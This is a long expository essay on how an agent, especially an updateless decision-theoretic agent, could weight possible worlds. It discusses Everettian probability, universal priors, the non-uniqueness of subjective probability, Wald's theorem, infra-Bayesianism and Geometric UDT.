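Philosophers of physics had already debated a similar idea. In quantum mechanics, each possible result of a measurement has a number called an amplitude. By the Born rule, a result's probability is the squared size of its amplitude, and laboratory frequencies agree with this. On the many-worlds interpretation, proposed by Hugh Everett in 1957, every possible result happens. The universe splits into branches that hardly affect one another, and in each branch a successor of the observer sees a different result. All the branches together make up one possible world, so an observer who wonders which branch they are in is uncertain about their location within that world.

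Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, considers Alice, who is about to measure whether a particle's spin is up or down. Simon Saunders had argued that Alice should feel uncertain which successor she will become. Greaves disagrees, because Alice knows that she will see up and that she will also see down. Asking which one she will see is like asking exactly where an electron is when it has no exact location. Greaves holds that the squared amplitudes instead measure how much Alice should care about each successor.

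The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace had tried to prove that rational agents must use these weights. One of their axioms requires Alice to be indifferent between two bets that differ only in how she carries out the same measurement. Greaves thinks this axiom is hard to justify if Alice isn't uncertain about anything, and therefore accepts the Born rule as a basic principle of rational action.

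Alice can use a caring measure to decide how to bet, but it must also give people a reason to believe quantum mechanics. Every sequence of results that the theory allows occurs in some branch, so unless the amplitudes have a meaning, the theory predicts little about what one observer will see except that anything is possible. Greaves conjectures that if Alice should care about her successors in proportion to the squared amplitudes, she should also treat her experimental results as evidence in the usual way.

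Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that the "up" branch of each measurement has a weight of 0.9 or 0.5. If she then sees ten ups in a row, she should favour 0.9 by $(0.9/0.5)^{10}$, or about 357 to one. Greaves supports this with a Dutch book argument. How much Alice cares about each of her successors fixes the odds at which she bets before a measurement. If she planned to revise her credences in some other way, a bookmaker could make her lose in every branch. Greaves admits that her argument doesn't apply to an agent who treats the results as irrelevant and never revises her credences, and she finds this worrying.

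This account doesn't carry over directly to Dai's caring reading. Greaves's Alice has ordinary credences about which theory is true, and her degrees of care apply only to the branches within a theory. If all possible worlds are real, worlds of both kinds exist, and there is no single true theory for the ten ups to confirm. An updateless agent would reach the same odds of 357 to one, but those odds would measure where, by its own weights, its next act matters most.

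### Price's objections

In *Probability in the Everett World*, Price doubts that results can confirm anything if all of them happen. An observer who accepts the many-worlds view sees heads on a quantum coin and infers that another branch contains tails. The universe as a whole is exactly as he predicted, whatever weight he gave to heads, so he has learned nothing about that weight. Greaves calls a related rule Naive Conditionalization. It treats any result the many-worlds theory allows as certain to happen, so any such result supports the theory against rivals that gave the result a lower probability. She thinks this consequence is absurd enough to refute the rule.

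Price defends the rule with a version of Sleeping Beauty. If a fair coin lands heads, researchers wake Beauty on one of five days, chosen at random. If it lands tails, they wake her on all five, and she forgets each awakening. On waking, she learns that it is Thursday. A Thursday awakening was certain after tails but had a probability of only 1/5 after heads, so it seems she should favour tails by five to one. In a second version, if the coin lands tails, a quantum measurement with five equally weighted results decides the day. She wakes only once in each branch, but if the many-worlds view is correct, she is certain to wake on Thursday in some branch. The same reasoning then favours tails, whichever day she wakes. Price concludes that the many-worlds view is at fault, not the reasoning.

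Not everyone has to accept the comparison. In the version with amnesia, a thirder and a double halfer would both favour tails by five to one, but Lewis's halfer would not. She divides the probability of tails among five awakenings, so Thursday after tails and Thursday after heads each have a probability of 1/10, and the odds stay even. Greaves's caring measure divides a world's weight among its branches in the same way, so her account of evidence has the same structure as the most disputed answer to Sleeping Beauty. A defender could say that dividing care among successors is easier to justify than dividing belief among awakenings.

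Price also worries about what makes one caring measure correct. He imagines a woman called Heretic who takes a measurement with two equally weighted branches but cares about them as if their weights were 1/3 and 2/3. She will prefer a prize in the branch she cares about more. If only one result happened each time, a long series of measurements would provide evidence against her weights. But on the many-worlds view, every series of results occurs in some branch, including those that match her weights. Greaves could appeal to her account of evidence to show that Heretic is mistaken, but Price points out that this account starts from betting odds, which depend on how much someone cares about each branch. The account therefore can't show which way of caring is right.

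Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, also asks why anyone should add up weighted values across branches. He imagines losing a leg to a shark. A hospital offers to replace it, and he would accept a small risk of dying in the operation. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up with no legs. This makes him much less willing, even if the copy is in another branch of very low weight. A risk of harm to oneself differs from a certain harm to someone else, and on the many-worlds view a small risk becomes a certain harm to somebody in a low-weight branch.

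Suppose an act gains 1 in a branch of weight 0.99 and loses 50 in a branch of weight 0.01. The weighted sum is +0.49, so the act is worth taking under the caring measure. Someone who thinks about the two successors as people might refuse to let one suffer so badly for the other's small gain. She might also buy lottery tickets that look like poor value, if many small sacrifices would guarantee that one successor becomes rich. Price argues that these attitudes are preferences about how the whole universe goes and that they are not irrational, though he doesn't claim they are correct.

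The same challenge applies to Dai's weights. In counterfactual mugging, if the agent plans to pay, someone in the tails world loses \$100 so that someone in the heads world gets \$10,000. If both people are real, this is a transfer between them, and an agent may have views about when such transfers are fair. Dai's algorithm allows for this because its utility function assigns values to whole lists of histories. But an agent with such preferences may have no set of world weights.

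### Uncertainty after the split

In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), Sebens and Carroll agree that Alice has nothing to be uncertain about before she measures. Afterwards, the universe has split but she briefly hasn't registered the result. A typical measuring device splits in less than $10^{-20}$ seconds, while a thought takes tens of milliseconds. Until she registers the result, each copy of Alice can wonder which branch she is in, and her probabilities are ordinary self-locating ones.

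Elga's principle of indifference seems to give the wrong probabilities here. Suppose Alice's particle has equally weighted up and down branches. Before she looks, Bob's device measures a second particle, but only in the "up" branch, which splits into two. Elga's principle gives "down" a probability of 1/2 before Bob's measurement and 1/3 after it. The Born rule gives 1/2 both times, and experiments support the Born rule. It is also odd that Alice's probability should change when nothing has happened to her or her device. (In realistic cases, the number of branches isn't even well defined.)

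Sebens and Carroll replace indifference with the principle that Alice's probabilities for where she is shouldn't depend on what happens elsewhere, provided no copies of her exist there. Their simplest argument uses two devices and two equally weighted branches. In one branch the first device shows a heart and the second shows a club, and in the other they show a diamond and a spade. They then rewire the second device so that the heart goes with the spade and the diamond with the club.

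The probability of a heart should be the same in both set-ups, because only the other device has changed. So should the probability of a spade, by parallel reasoning about the first device. But the spade was in the diamond's branch before the rewiring and is in the heart's branch after it, so the heart and the diamond must be equally likely. This argument works only if the branches have equal weights, since otherwise the rewiring would change the state of the second device.

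Splitting unequal branches into equal ones lets us work out their probabilities. After Bob's measurement, the branches have weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If a distant measurement splits the "down" branch, which has weight 1/2, into two equal parts, there are four branches of weight 1/4, each with a probability of 1/4. "Down" includes two of them, so its probability is 1/2. The distant measurement can't have changed that probability, so it was also 1/2 before the split.

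On this account, frequencies can confirm quantum mechanics in the usual way. Alice should think it unlikely that she is in a branch whose record differs greatly from the Born rule's predictions, so such a record would count against the theory. This is a clear advantage over the caring measure. But the argument depends on a principle about self-locating probabilities, and Adlam would deny that anything beyond the laws of probability constrains them. The account also doesn't directly tell Alice how to act before the split. Greaves considered a similar approach, in which Alice now adopts the strategy she would follow once she was uncertain. She accepted that it worked, but thought it obscured the real reason for the strategy, which is that Alice cares about all her successors.

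Sebens and Carroll's approach resembles Dai's second reading, in which all worlds are real and an agent is uncertain which one it is in. They answer Dai's complaint that there is no reason to favour one location over another, but only for branches of a single quantum universe. One reader of Dai's post doubted that the Born rule helps with possible worlds in general, because quantum mechanics is false in infinitely many of them. Another replied that an objective weighting for one set of worlds gave a little hope of finding one for all possible worlds.

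### Weights from the length of programs

The best-known proposal for weighting all possible worlds is a universal prior, such as the Solomonoff prior that cousin_it used. Each hypothesis is a program for a universal Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer, and shorter programs get more weight. There are $2^n$ programs of $n$ bits. If each had a weight of $2^{-n}$, the weights at each length would add up to 1, so the total over all lengths would be infinite. A weight proportional to $2^{-n}/n^2$ is one way to keep the total finite.

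This fits the ordinary preference for simple explanations. A program in which the sun stops rising on a particular date needs extra bits to specify the date, so it has less weight. But a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, and Dai asked where the information for choosing the machine came from. Matolcsi's man could pick a machine with "Bigfoot is next door" built into its programming language, which would make his hypothesis short.

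Defenders of universal priors reply that the choice of machine makes only a limited difference. If a program of $k$ bits lets one machine imitate another, the first machine gives each hypothesis at least roughly $2^{-k}$ times the weight the second gives it, and enough evidence will overcome that gap. If $k$ is 100, the gap can be a factor of about $10^{30}$. Matolcsi answers that he doesn't have unlimited evidence and wants to know now whether to open the door.

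He has three further objections:

- Universal priors assume that a computer program could produce everything we observe. Suppose trustworthy aliens say that they have a device that can tell whether any program will ever stop, which no program can do in general. An agent with such a prior would have to be certain that they were wrong.
- A program that produces one person's observations has to specify the laws of nature and also where that person is. The prior therefore favours places that are easy to describe.
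- Advanced civilizations may run simulations of people at important moments in history, perhaps to influence the predictions of others who reason in this way. Matolcsi thinks that even a one-in-a-billion chance that a civilization spends a billionth of its resources on this could outweigh the real cases. Estimates about something as ordinary as rain would then depend on what the simulators want.

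Matolcsi thinks a different formalism may solve the problem about location, but that the other problems affect every formal prior he can think of. One commenter objected that an unintuitive result might show that our intuitions about probability are wrong, and that any theory has to start from some prior.

Dai's updateless agent avoids the problem about location because its world programs produce whole histories rather than one person's observations. The other objections look different if the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world. Choosing a machine then means choosing whom to care about, which isn't a factual error. Giving no weight to worlds that no program can produce means not caring about anyone in them. A simulation matters as much as the agent cares about what its act does there.

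But it isn't clear that we should care more about people because their world is simpler. If describing one world takes ten more bits than describing another, an agent with these weights will care roughly a thousand times less about the people in it, although they may suffer just as much. Price makes a similar complaint about low-weight branches. He thinks that we discount unlikely outcomes because they probably won't happen, and that this reason doesn't apply if they all happen.

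### Which prior an updateless agent should keep

Even if the weights have a good source, an updateless agent still has to decide which version of them to keep. An early prior may contain mistakes, as Wyeth pointed out about mathematics, and a recent one may already reflect the evidence that the agent was supposed to ignore.

An early prior may also leave out possibilities the agent hadn't thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) addresses this by letting the agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of something new and then reconsider its plan from the revised prior. For example, an agent that has never thought about predictors might meet Omega, who tells it the coin landed tails and asks for \$100. The agent will pay if it adds the whole game to its prior, with equal weights for heads and tails, but will refuse if it adds only the tails world it has just encountered.

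The agent therefore has to separate learning that such a game is possible from learning how the coin landed. That is fairly easy here, but the agent's experiences also affect which possibilities occur to it. Meeting Omega may make it think of Omega without making it think of No-mega, who rewards people for refusing. A prior that grows in this way can favour whatever the agent happens to have met, even if the agent never updates.

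What counts as a good revision also depends on whether the weights are beliefs or values. If they are beliefs, the agent might aim for the prior it would have been reasonable to hold before it saw any evidence. If they are values, the agent has no obvious reason to defer to its past self, just as few adults think they should serve the values they had at fifteen. But if the agent acts on its present values, and seeing tails has made it stop caring about the heads world, it will refuse to pay Omega. Dai's agent is similar, since it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations.

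Some commenters on Dai's 2009 post discussed whether preferences can change at all. One argued that an agent's preferences may stay fixed while it finds out what they are, much as a program's code determines whether the program will ever stop, even if nobody can work out the answer. On this view, a moral argument can lead an agent to correct its weights without changing what it really cares about. But such a correction is hard to tell from an ordinary change in preferences. An agent could see the coin land tails, conclude that it had never really cared about the heads world, and keep its \$100 while still claiming to be updateless.

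## Whether the weights can be separated from values, or dispensed with

An agent's choices can't show whether its weights on worlds are beliefs or degrees of care, because each world's weight enters a plan's score only multiplied by the value of what happens there.

### Trading weight for utility

Suppose that plan $f$ leads to a value of $u_i(f)$ in world $i$, which has weight $w_i$. The plan's score is

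$$V(f) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(f).$$

For any positive number $c$, you can multiply one world's weight by $c$ and divide all its utilities by $c$. Every plan keeps its score, so the ranking of plans stays the same. If the weights no longer add up to 1, you can divide them all by their sum, which divides every score by the same number and preserves the ranking.

Here are two agents facing counterfactual mugging, where paying costs \$100 after tails and gains \$10,000 after heads.

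| | Tails | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: weight of the world | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1: utility of a dollar | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2: weight of the world | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2: utility of a dollar | 5/9 | 5 |
| What paying adds to either agent's score | −50 | +5,000 |

Agent 1 seems to think that the coin is fair. Agent 2 seems almost sure of tails, but values a dollar nine times as much after heads. The two agree about every plan, whatever sums Omega names. Dai relied on this in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, where he made sense of the caring reading by pointing out that the weights are multiplied by utilities.

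Observing how the agents learn doesn't separate their weights from their values either. When evidence rules out a world, both agents drop that world's term and keep the same products of weight and utility for the others, so both can conditionalize and still agree. A difference in weight can be offset by a difference in utility unless one of the weights is zero. An agent that gives heads zero weight will refuse to pay Omega, whatever finite utility it assigns to a dollar after heads.

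### Savage's assumption

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem seems to contradict this. It concerns preferences between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms maximizes expected utility with a unique probability for each state. But the proof of uniqueness assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

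Currencies show what goes wrong without that assumption. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if the government wins an election and two euros if the opposition wins. A woman doesn't mind whether she gets €1 if the government wins or €1 if the opposition wins. If euros are worth the same to her in both cases, her probability for each result is 1/2. But she also doesn't mind whether she gets \$2 if the government wins or \$1 if the opposition wins, since either prize would be worth €2. Someone who assumes that dollars keep their value will conclude that her probability for an opposition win is 2/3. Either assumption, combined with the matching probabilities, predicts all her bets correctly. Matolcsi used chocolate to try to find a stake that keeps its value, but the woman's bets can't show that a stake does so.

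Savage's axioms rule out some ways for values to depend on the state, such as preferring outcome A to outcome B in the rain and B to A in the sun. But they do let everything matter twice as much in the rain, which is enough to change the probabilities. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane analysed the problem in 1990. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, infinitely many priors fit the same preferences. Even if a person's beliefs are probabilities and her choices obey all the axioms, no choice could test whether Savage's theorem assigns her the probabilities she actually has.

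Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* gives axioms for these more general preferences, where the value of an outcome depends on the event and the probabilities are not unique. It then offers an economic reason for singling out one distribution as the agent's "subjective probabilities". There are simpler ways to choose a distribution for the woman with the euros. She can say what she thinks of the opposition's chances and explain why. Opinion polls are relevant to her reasons, but not to what a euro is worth to her.

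It is harder to see what would separate weights from values for an updateless agent whose weights measure care. If the agent cares a thousand times less about people in a complicated world, we can put the factor of a thousand either in that world's weight or in the utility of their lives. On the caring reading, the choice is just a convention, because the agent has no further opinion about that world that the weight could represent correctly or incorrectly.

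### Preferences between events

Savage's acts can pair any outcome with any state, even when the two could never occur together. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such pairings in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by having agents rank events instead. An event is a set of possibilities, and doing a particular act is one such event. The value of an event is the agent's expected utility given that it happens, as Jeffrey explains in a later chapter, *Decision*. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms for preferences of this kind, and the probabilities they yield are usually not unique either.

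Nesov found a simple way to see why, which he posted in 2009 as *Bayesian Utility*. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of possibility $x$ and $u(x)$ its utility, scaled so that every utility is positive and the average is 1. Define $q(x) = p(x)\,u(x)$. Adding up $p$ and $q$ over the possibilities in an event $A$ gives two totals, $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$, and the expected utility of $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \frac{Q(A)}{P(A)}.$$

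$Q$ obeys the same rules as a probability, and Nesov called it "shouldness". Samet and Schmeidler (2019) note that Bolker's axioms likewise guarantee that preferences can be represented by a ratio of two measures.

One reader objected that acts usually change the chances of outcomes without ruling any out. Nesov answered by dividing the outcomes more finely. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, and an act would make the second 80% likely. Each outcome can be split into a part where the agent does the act and a part where it doesn't. Doing the act rules out the parts without it and leaves the parts with it, which have weights of 0.1 and 0.4, or odds of one to four.

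If you draw each event as a point with $P$ across and $Q$ up, its expected utility is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Tilting the axes a little changes all the slopes but not their order. In symbols, you can replace the two measures with mixtures of them,

$$p' = \alpha p + (1-\alpha)q, \qquad q' = \beta p + (1-\beta)q,$$

as long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$ and the new numbers stay positive. The table applies this with $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\beta = 0$ to a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella.

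| | $p$ | $u$ | $p'$ | $u' = q'/p'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it, rain | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.275 | 1.09 |
| Takes it, dry | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Leaves it, rain | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Leaves it, dry | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.325 | 1.23 |

In the original description, taking the umbrella is worth 1.1 and leaving it is worth 0.9. In the new one, they are worth about 1.05 and 0.95, so she still takes it. But the chance of rain was originally 1/2 whatever she did, and it is now 52% if she takes the umbrella and 32% if she leaves it. The same preferences fit a woman who thinks her umbrella has nothing to do with the weather and a woman who thinks taking it is a sign of rain. (This equivalence holds for an agent that ranks acts by expected utility given the act, as evidential decision theory does.)

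The freedom to use a different probability disappears if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Apart from rescaling, a new probability has the form $p + kq = p(1 + ku)$, where $p$ is the old probability, $u$ is utility and $q = pu$. Without either limit, this is negative somewhere for every nonzero $k$, so it cannot be a probability. If utilities are bounded, some nonzero values of $k$ always work.

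Nesov concluded that there is "nothing inherently 'epistemic' about $P$". He also showed that preferences limit which priors are possible. Suppose an agent prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, where the three are separate possibilities. If they are equally likely, the agent must prefer "$a$ or $c$" to "$b$ or $c$". Unequal probabilities can reverse that order. With utilities of 3, 2 and 0 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, "$a$ or $c$" is worth 0.75 and "$b$ or $c$" is worth 1.33. An agent with these preferences can't have a prior that makes the three equally likely, whatever its utilities are. Nesov inferred that choosing a prior is part of describing what an agent wants, and that since human values are complicated, we shouldn't expect a simple prior.

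Several readers thought he had gone too far. One accepted the transformation but said that his slogan, "No simple morality, no simple probability", did not follow from it. Another pointed out that agents can't choose most events. If one considers only the available acts, adjusting the utilities may be enough to fit any ranking to a given prior. Nesov agreed that this could happen but said it wasn't guaranteed. The objection matters for updateless agents because they can choose a plan but not whether the coin landed heads.

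### When an agent has weights at all

So far every world has had a product of weight and utility, even if nobody could say how to divide it into the two factors. Dai's general form in *Towards a New Decision Theory* doesn't guarantee that each world has such a product, because it allows any utility function over the joint histories of all the worlds.

Suppose two languages are dying, and in each of two worlds the agent has time to record only one of them. The agent wants each language to survive in at least one world. Let (A, B) mean that it records language A in the first world and B in the second. It prefers (A, B) to (A, A), and (B, A) to (B, B). This is the vaccine game with worlds in place of copies, and again no sum of separate values for the two worlds can express both preferences.

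This preference makes sense if both worlds are real, but it is hard to understand if only one is, because then one language survives and the other is lost whatever the plan. The usual reason for thinking that an agent has weights is that only one of the possible worlds happens. The caring reading removes that reason by supposing that all of them are real.

A strong enough form of independence between worlds lets us write the value of a plan as a sum, $v_1(E_1) + v_2(E_2) + \dots$, where $E_i$ is the history of world $i$. But each $v_i$ combines weight and utility, and to separate the two we again have to assume that something is worth the same in every world.

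The best-known argument for independence comes from the economist Peter Hammond, who showed in 1988 that an agent must obey the axiom if it carries out its plans and, at each point, considers only what can still happen. Suppose an agent prefers the plan "B if heads, C if tails" to "A if heads, C if tails", but would prefer A to B after the coin lands heads. If it starts with the plan containing A, a trader can charge it a small fee to switch to the plan containing B before the toss, and another to switch back if the coin lands heads. The agent ends up with what its original plan would have given it, minus two fees if the coin lands heads and one if it lands tails.

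An agent that sticks to the plan with B refuses the second trade. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this "resolute choice" in 1990. It requires giving up Hammond's assumption that only what can still happen matters, which an updateless agent has already done. An updateless agent can therefore violate independence without being exploited by the trader. That doesn't show that it ought to, since an agent that maximizes a weighted sum and never updates is just as safe from exploitation.

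Dai (March 2026) recalled that UDT came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. But his algorithm still averages over the histories that are possible according to the mathematical intuition, so it assumes independence for logical uncertainty. He said that, as far as he knew, the right way to handle that uncertainty was still an open problem.

### Wald's theorem

A different argument for weights starts from the idea that an agent shouldn't choose a plan when another one is better for it in some worlds and worse in none. Such a plan is called dominated. The statistician Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s that avoiding dominated plans leads back to weighted sums. Demski explains the result in *Complete Class* (2018). In a finite problem where the agent can also randomize between plans, every undominated plan maximizes

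$$\sum_i w_i\,u_i(f)$$

for some weights $w_i$.

Suppose an agent must choose among three plans, whose payoffs in two possible worlds are (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10). If the first world has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the plans score $10w$, 6 and $10(1-w)$. The first plan is best when $w$ is above 0.6, the second when $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the third when $w$ is below 0.4. Each plan is therefore reasonable under some weights, and choosing (6, 6) shows only that the agent's weights are fairly even.

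If (4, 4) replaces (6, 6), no weights select it, because for any $w$, either $10w$ or $10(1-w)$ is at least 5. The agent can do better by tossing a fair coin between the other two plans, which gives it an even chance of 10 or 0 in each world. The mixture's average payoffs, (5, 5), beat (4, 4) in both worlds.

The proof generalizes this picture. Each plan or mixture is a point, with one axis for each world. Because mixing is allowed, the points fill a region with no dents. If a plan is undominated, no point of the region lies up and to the right of it. A straight line (or in more dimensions, a flat surface) through the plan's point then separates the region from all the better points. The tilt of that line gives the weights. At (6, 6), there is one such line for each $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6.

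Some weights may have to be zero if the agent has infinitely many options. Suppose a forecaster states a chance of rain, $r$, and loses $(1-r)^2$ if it rains and $r^2$ if it stays dry. Stating 0 is undominated, because every other forecast loses more if it stays dry. But with weight $w$ on rain, the best forecast is $r = w$, so 0 is best only if rain has zero weight.

The weights in the theorem need not be beliefs. Demski points out that the proof works just as well if each axis stands for a person instead of a world. In that case, any collective decision that can't be improved for one person without harming another maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. This is close to an argument for utilitarianism by the economist John Harsanyi. Demski calls the resemblance a mathematical pun and warns that social utility and expected utility needn't be the same thing just because one proof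 yields both.

Andrew Critch showed that when the people also disagree about the facts, their weights change as evidence comes in, shifting toward those who gave that evidence a higher probability. If two partners start with equal weights, and one gives rain a probability of 80% while the other gives it 20%, then after it rains their best joint plan counts the first partner's wishes four times as much as the second's.

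The argument also depends on how the agent regards the coin it tosses. Demski sketches a way to avoid assuming the coin's probabilities, which includes treating each result of the toss as part of the world. The two worlds then become four. The mixture yields 10 in two of them and 0 in the other two, so it doesn't dominate a guaranteed 4. The agent must already be willing to average over tosses to prefer the mixture.

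According to *There are no coherence theorems*, Wald's result doesn't show that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies. One gap in the argument is that the weights may differ from problem to problem. Suppose an agent chooses twice between (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10). It picks (10, 0) the first time, which requires $w$ to be at least 0.6, and (0, 10) the second time, which requires $w$ to be at most 0.4. Neither choice is dominated on its own. But if the payoffs add up, the agent gets (10, 10) in total, and choosing (6, 6) both times would have given it (12, 12).

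An agent that plans for both choices together avoids this loss. The theorem therefore seems to apply most naturally to an agent that chooses one plan for its whole life. A commenter on *On expected utility, part 4* similarly noted that what Savage's theorem calls an act may really be a policy. For the absent-minded driver, an act in Savage's sense is a rule for all intersections, not the choice to exit at one of them.

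### Choosing by the worst case

An agent with no idea how to weight the worlds could choose the plan whose worst payoff is highest. Among plans that pay (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10) in two possible worlds, that is (6, 6). If (4, 4) replaces (6, 6), the best choice is to randomize evenly between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which gives an expected payoff of 5 in each world. These guarantees hold whichever world is actual, so the agent doesn't need to judge how likely each world is.

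The worst-case chooser avoids an arbitrary choice of weights, but it still needs an arbitrary choice of scale to compare utilities between worlds, because otherwise it can't tell which payoff is the worst. Suppose we multiply every utility in the second world by ten. An agent with weights can divide that world's weight by ten and make the same choices as before. The worst-case chooser now faces (10, 0), (6, 60) and (0, 100), and it switches to a mixture that follows the first plan 84% of the time and the middle one otherwise, which gives an expected utility of about 9.4 in each world.

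The rule is also extremely cautious. If one plan yields 100 in every world but one, where it yields 0, and another yields 1 everywhere, the rule selects the second. If some world turns out as badly as possible whatever the agent does, all plans tie. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that treats heads and tails as two worlds of unknown weight will refuse to pay, because its worst result is −\$100 if it pays and \$0 if it refuses. Refusing gives up \$4,950 on average, even though the agent knows the coin was fair.

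### Sets of distributions

An agent can use the probabilities it has and be cautious only about the rest. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Diffractor introduced in 2020, does this by replacing the single prior with a set of distributions. The agent scores each plan by its lowest expected utility across the set, then picks the plan with the highest score. This is the same as maximizing ordinary expected utility if the set has one member, and the same as the worst-case rule if it contains every distribution.

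No-mega rewards people for refusing Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability $p$ and Omega otherwise, planning to pay is worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ and planning to refuse is worth $10{,}000p$. If the agent knows only that $p$ is between 0 and 0.2, paying is worth at least \$3,960, while refusing may be worth nothing, so it pays without having to settle on a value of $p$. But it would also pay if $p$ could be anything from 0 to 0.9, even though paying then guarantees only \$495. At the middle of that range, refusing is worth \$4,500 and paying about \$2,720.

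Sometimes no single set of weights can match choices of this kind. Daniel Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A cautious agent would rather win a prize for drawing red, with a known chance of 1/3, than for drawing black, whose chance could be 0. But it would rather win the prize for drawing black or yellow, with a known chance of 2/3, than for drawing red or yellow, whose chance could be as low as 1/3. Under any single distribution, the first preference requires red to be more likely than black, and the second requires black to be more likely than red. The second pair of bets adds a prize for yellow to both bets in the first pair, so the agent violates independence.

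This makes learning difficult. Suppose the agent wins the prize if the ball is yellow, and otherwise wins only if it names the right colour, red or black. In advance, its best plan is to name black. Then it learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it conditionalizes every distribution in its set, the chance of red is at least 1/3 and the chance of black could be 0, so it wants to name red instead.

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping a record of what each distribution expected from the possibilities it has ruled out. If $y$ is the chance of yellow, naming black is worth $(2/3 - y) + y = 2/3$ under every distribution, while naming red is worth $1/3 + y$, which may be only 1/3, so the agent sticks to black. To get the right answer, it has to remember what it would have won in worlds it knows aren't actual. An agent with a single prior can forget this here, because yellow adds the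 same amount whichever colour it names.

The agent still has to choose the set. It could be less cautious and prefer one plan to another only when every distribution in the set agrees, a rule called maximality. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* criticizes this rule because its verdicts can jump when the edge of the set moves slightly. For example, (10, 0) beats (6, 6) whenever $w$ is above 0.6. If the set runs from 0.61 to 0.9, maximality favours (10, 0), but if it runs from 0.59 to 0.9, the rule gives no verdict. Using the midpoint of the range avoids the jump, but with only two worlds this is the same as using a single weight of about 0.75, so the agent could have started with that weight instead of a set.

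### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) treats the choice of a plan as a negotiation. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses, and each hypothesis has a fallback, which is what it would get if the agent updated on its evidence and then acted. The agent chooses the plan that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over their fallbacks, a rule John Nash proposed for bargaining between people.

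Suppose the plans are again (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10), each world is treated as a hypothesis, and the fallback is (4, 0). The plan (6, 6) gives gains of 2 and 6, whose product is 12. A mixture that follows (6, 6) three times in four and (10, 0) otherwise yields (7, 4.5). Its gains are 3 and 4.5, and their product, 13.5, is the highest possible. The same mixture is also among the best plans for an agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. These weights are inversely proportional to the gains, so the bargain determines them and doesn't need them as inputs.

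Exchanging weight and utility also leaves this rule's choice unchanged. If every utility in the second world is ten times as large, so is every gain there, and all the products grow by the same factor. The agent therefore doesn't need a common scale between worlds, which the worst-case rule did require.

Bargaining also protects the agent from its early mistakes. An agent that once gave 1% to "123 + 456 = 600" might otherwise have to pay \$100 for a prize it could never have won. Under the bargaining rule, there is no deal, because the hypothesis that the sum is 579 would lose \$100 and gain nothing. For the same reason, the agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging if heads and tails are separate hypotheses. It pays if a single hypothesis includes both results of a fair coin, because the expected gain under that hypothesis is \$4,950. In the symmetric version, where Omega asks for \$100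 however the coin lands, heads and tails each gain \$9,900, so the agent pays either way.

So the result depends heavily on how we divide the possibilities into hypotheses, which the rule doesn't specify. Suppose 10 units can be split in any proportion between two hypotheses, and both get nothing without an agreement. The product of their gains is highest when each gets 5. If we divide the first hypothesis into two that have the same values, its gain enters the product twice, and the highest product now gives it 6.67 units and the other 3.33.

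Demski acknowledges another weakness in *Geometric UDT*. If two hypotheses have directly opposed interests, one can gain only if the other loses, so at best both gain nothing. The product is then zero however the other hypotheses fare, and the agent is indifferent between the fallback and a plan that would help all the others and harm none. One reader observed that a single conflicting pair ruins the bargain for every hypothesis. Demski thinks the rule can probably be improved.

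Another reader asked whether the right prior depends on one's values. The reply in the comments on *Geometric UDT* was that preferences already depend on both probabilities and utilities in standard decision theory, and that UDT blurs the line between them further. The bargaining rule doesn't make that line clearer. An agent can give one hypothesis more influence by raising that hypothesis's gain to a higher power in the product. The powers then act as weights, and the agent could choose them because it finds the hypothesis more likely or because it cares more about what happens if the hypothesis is true.
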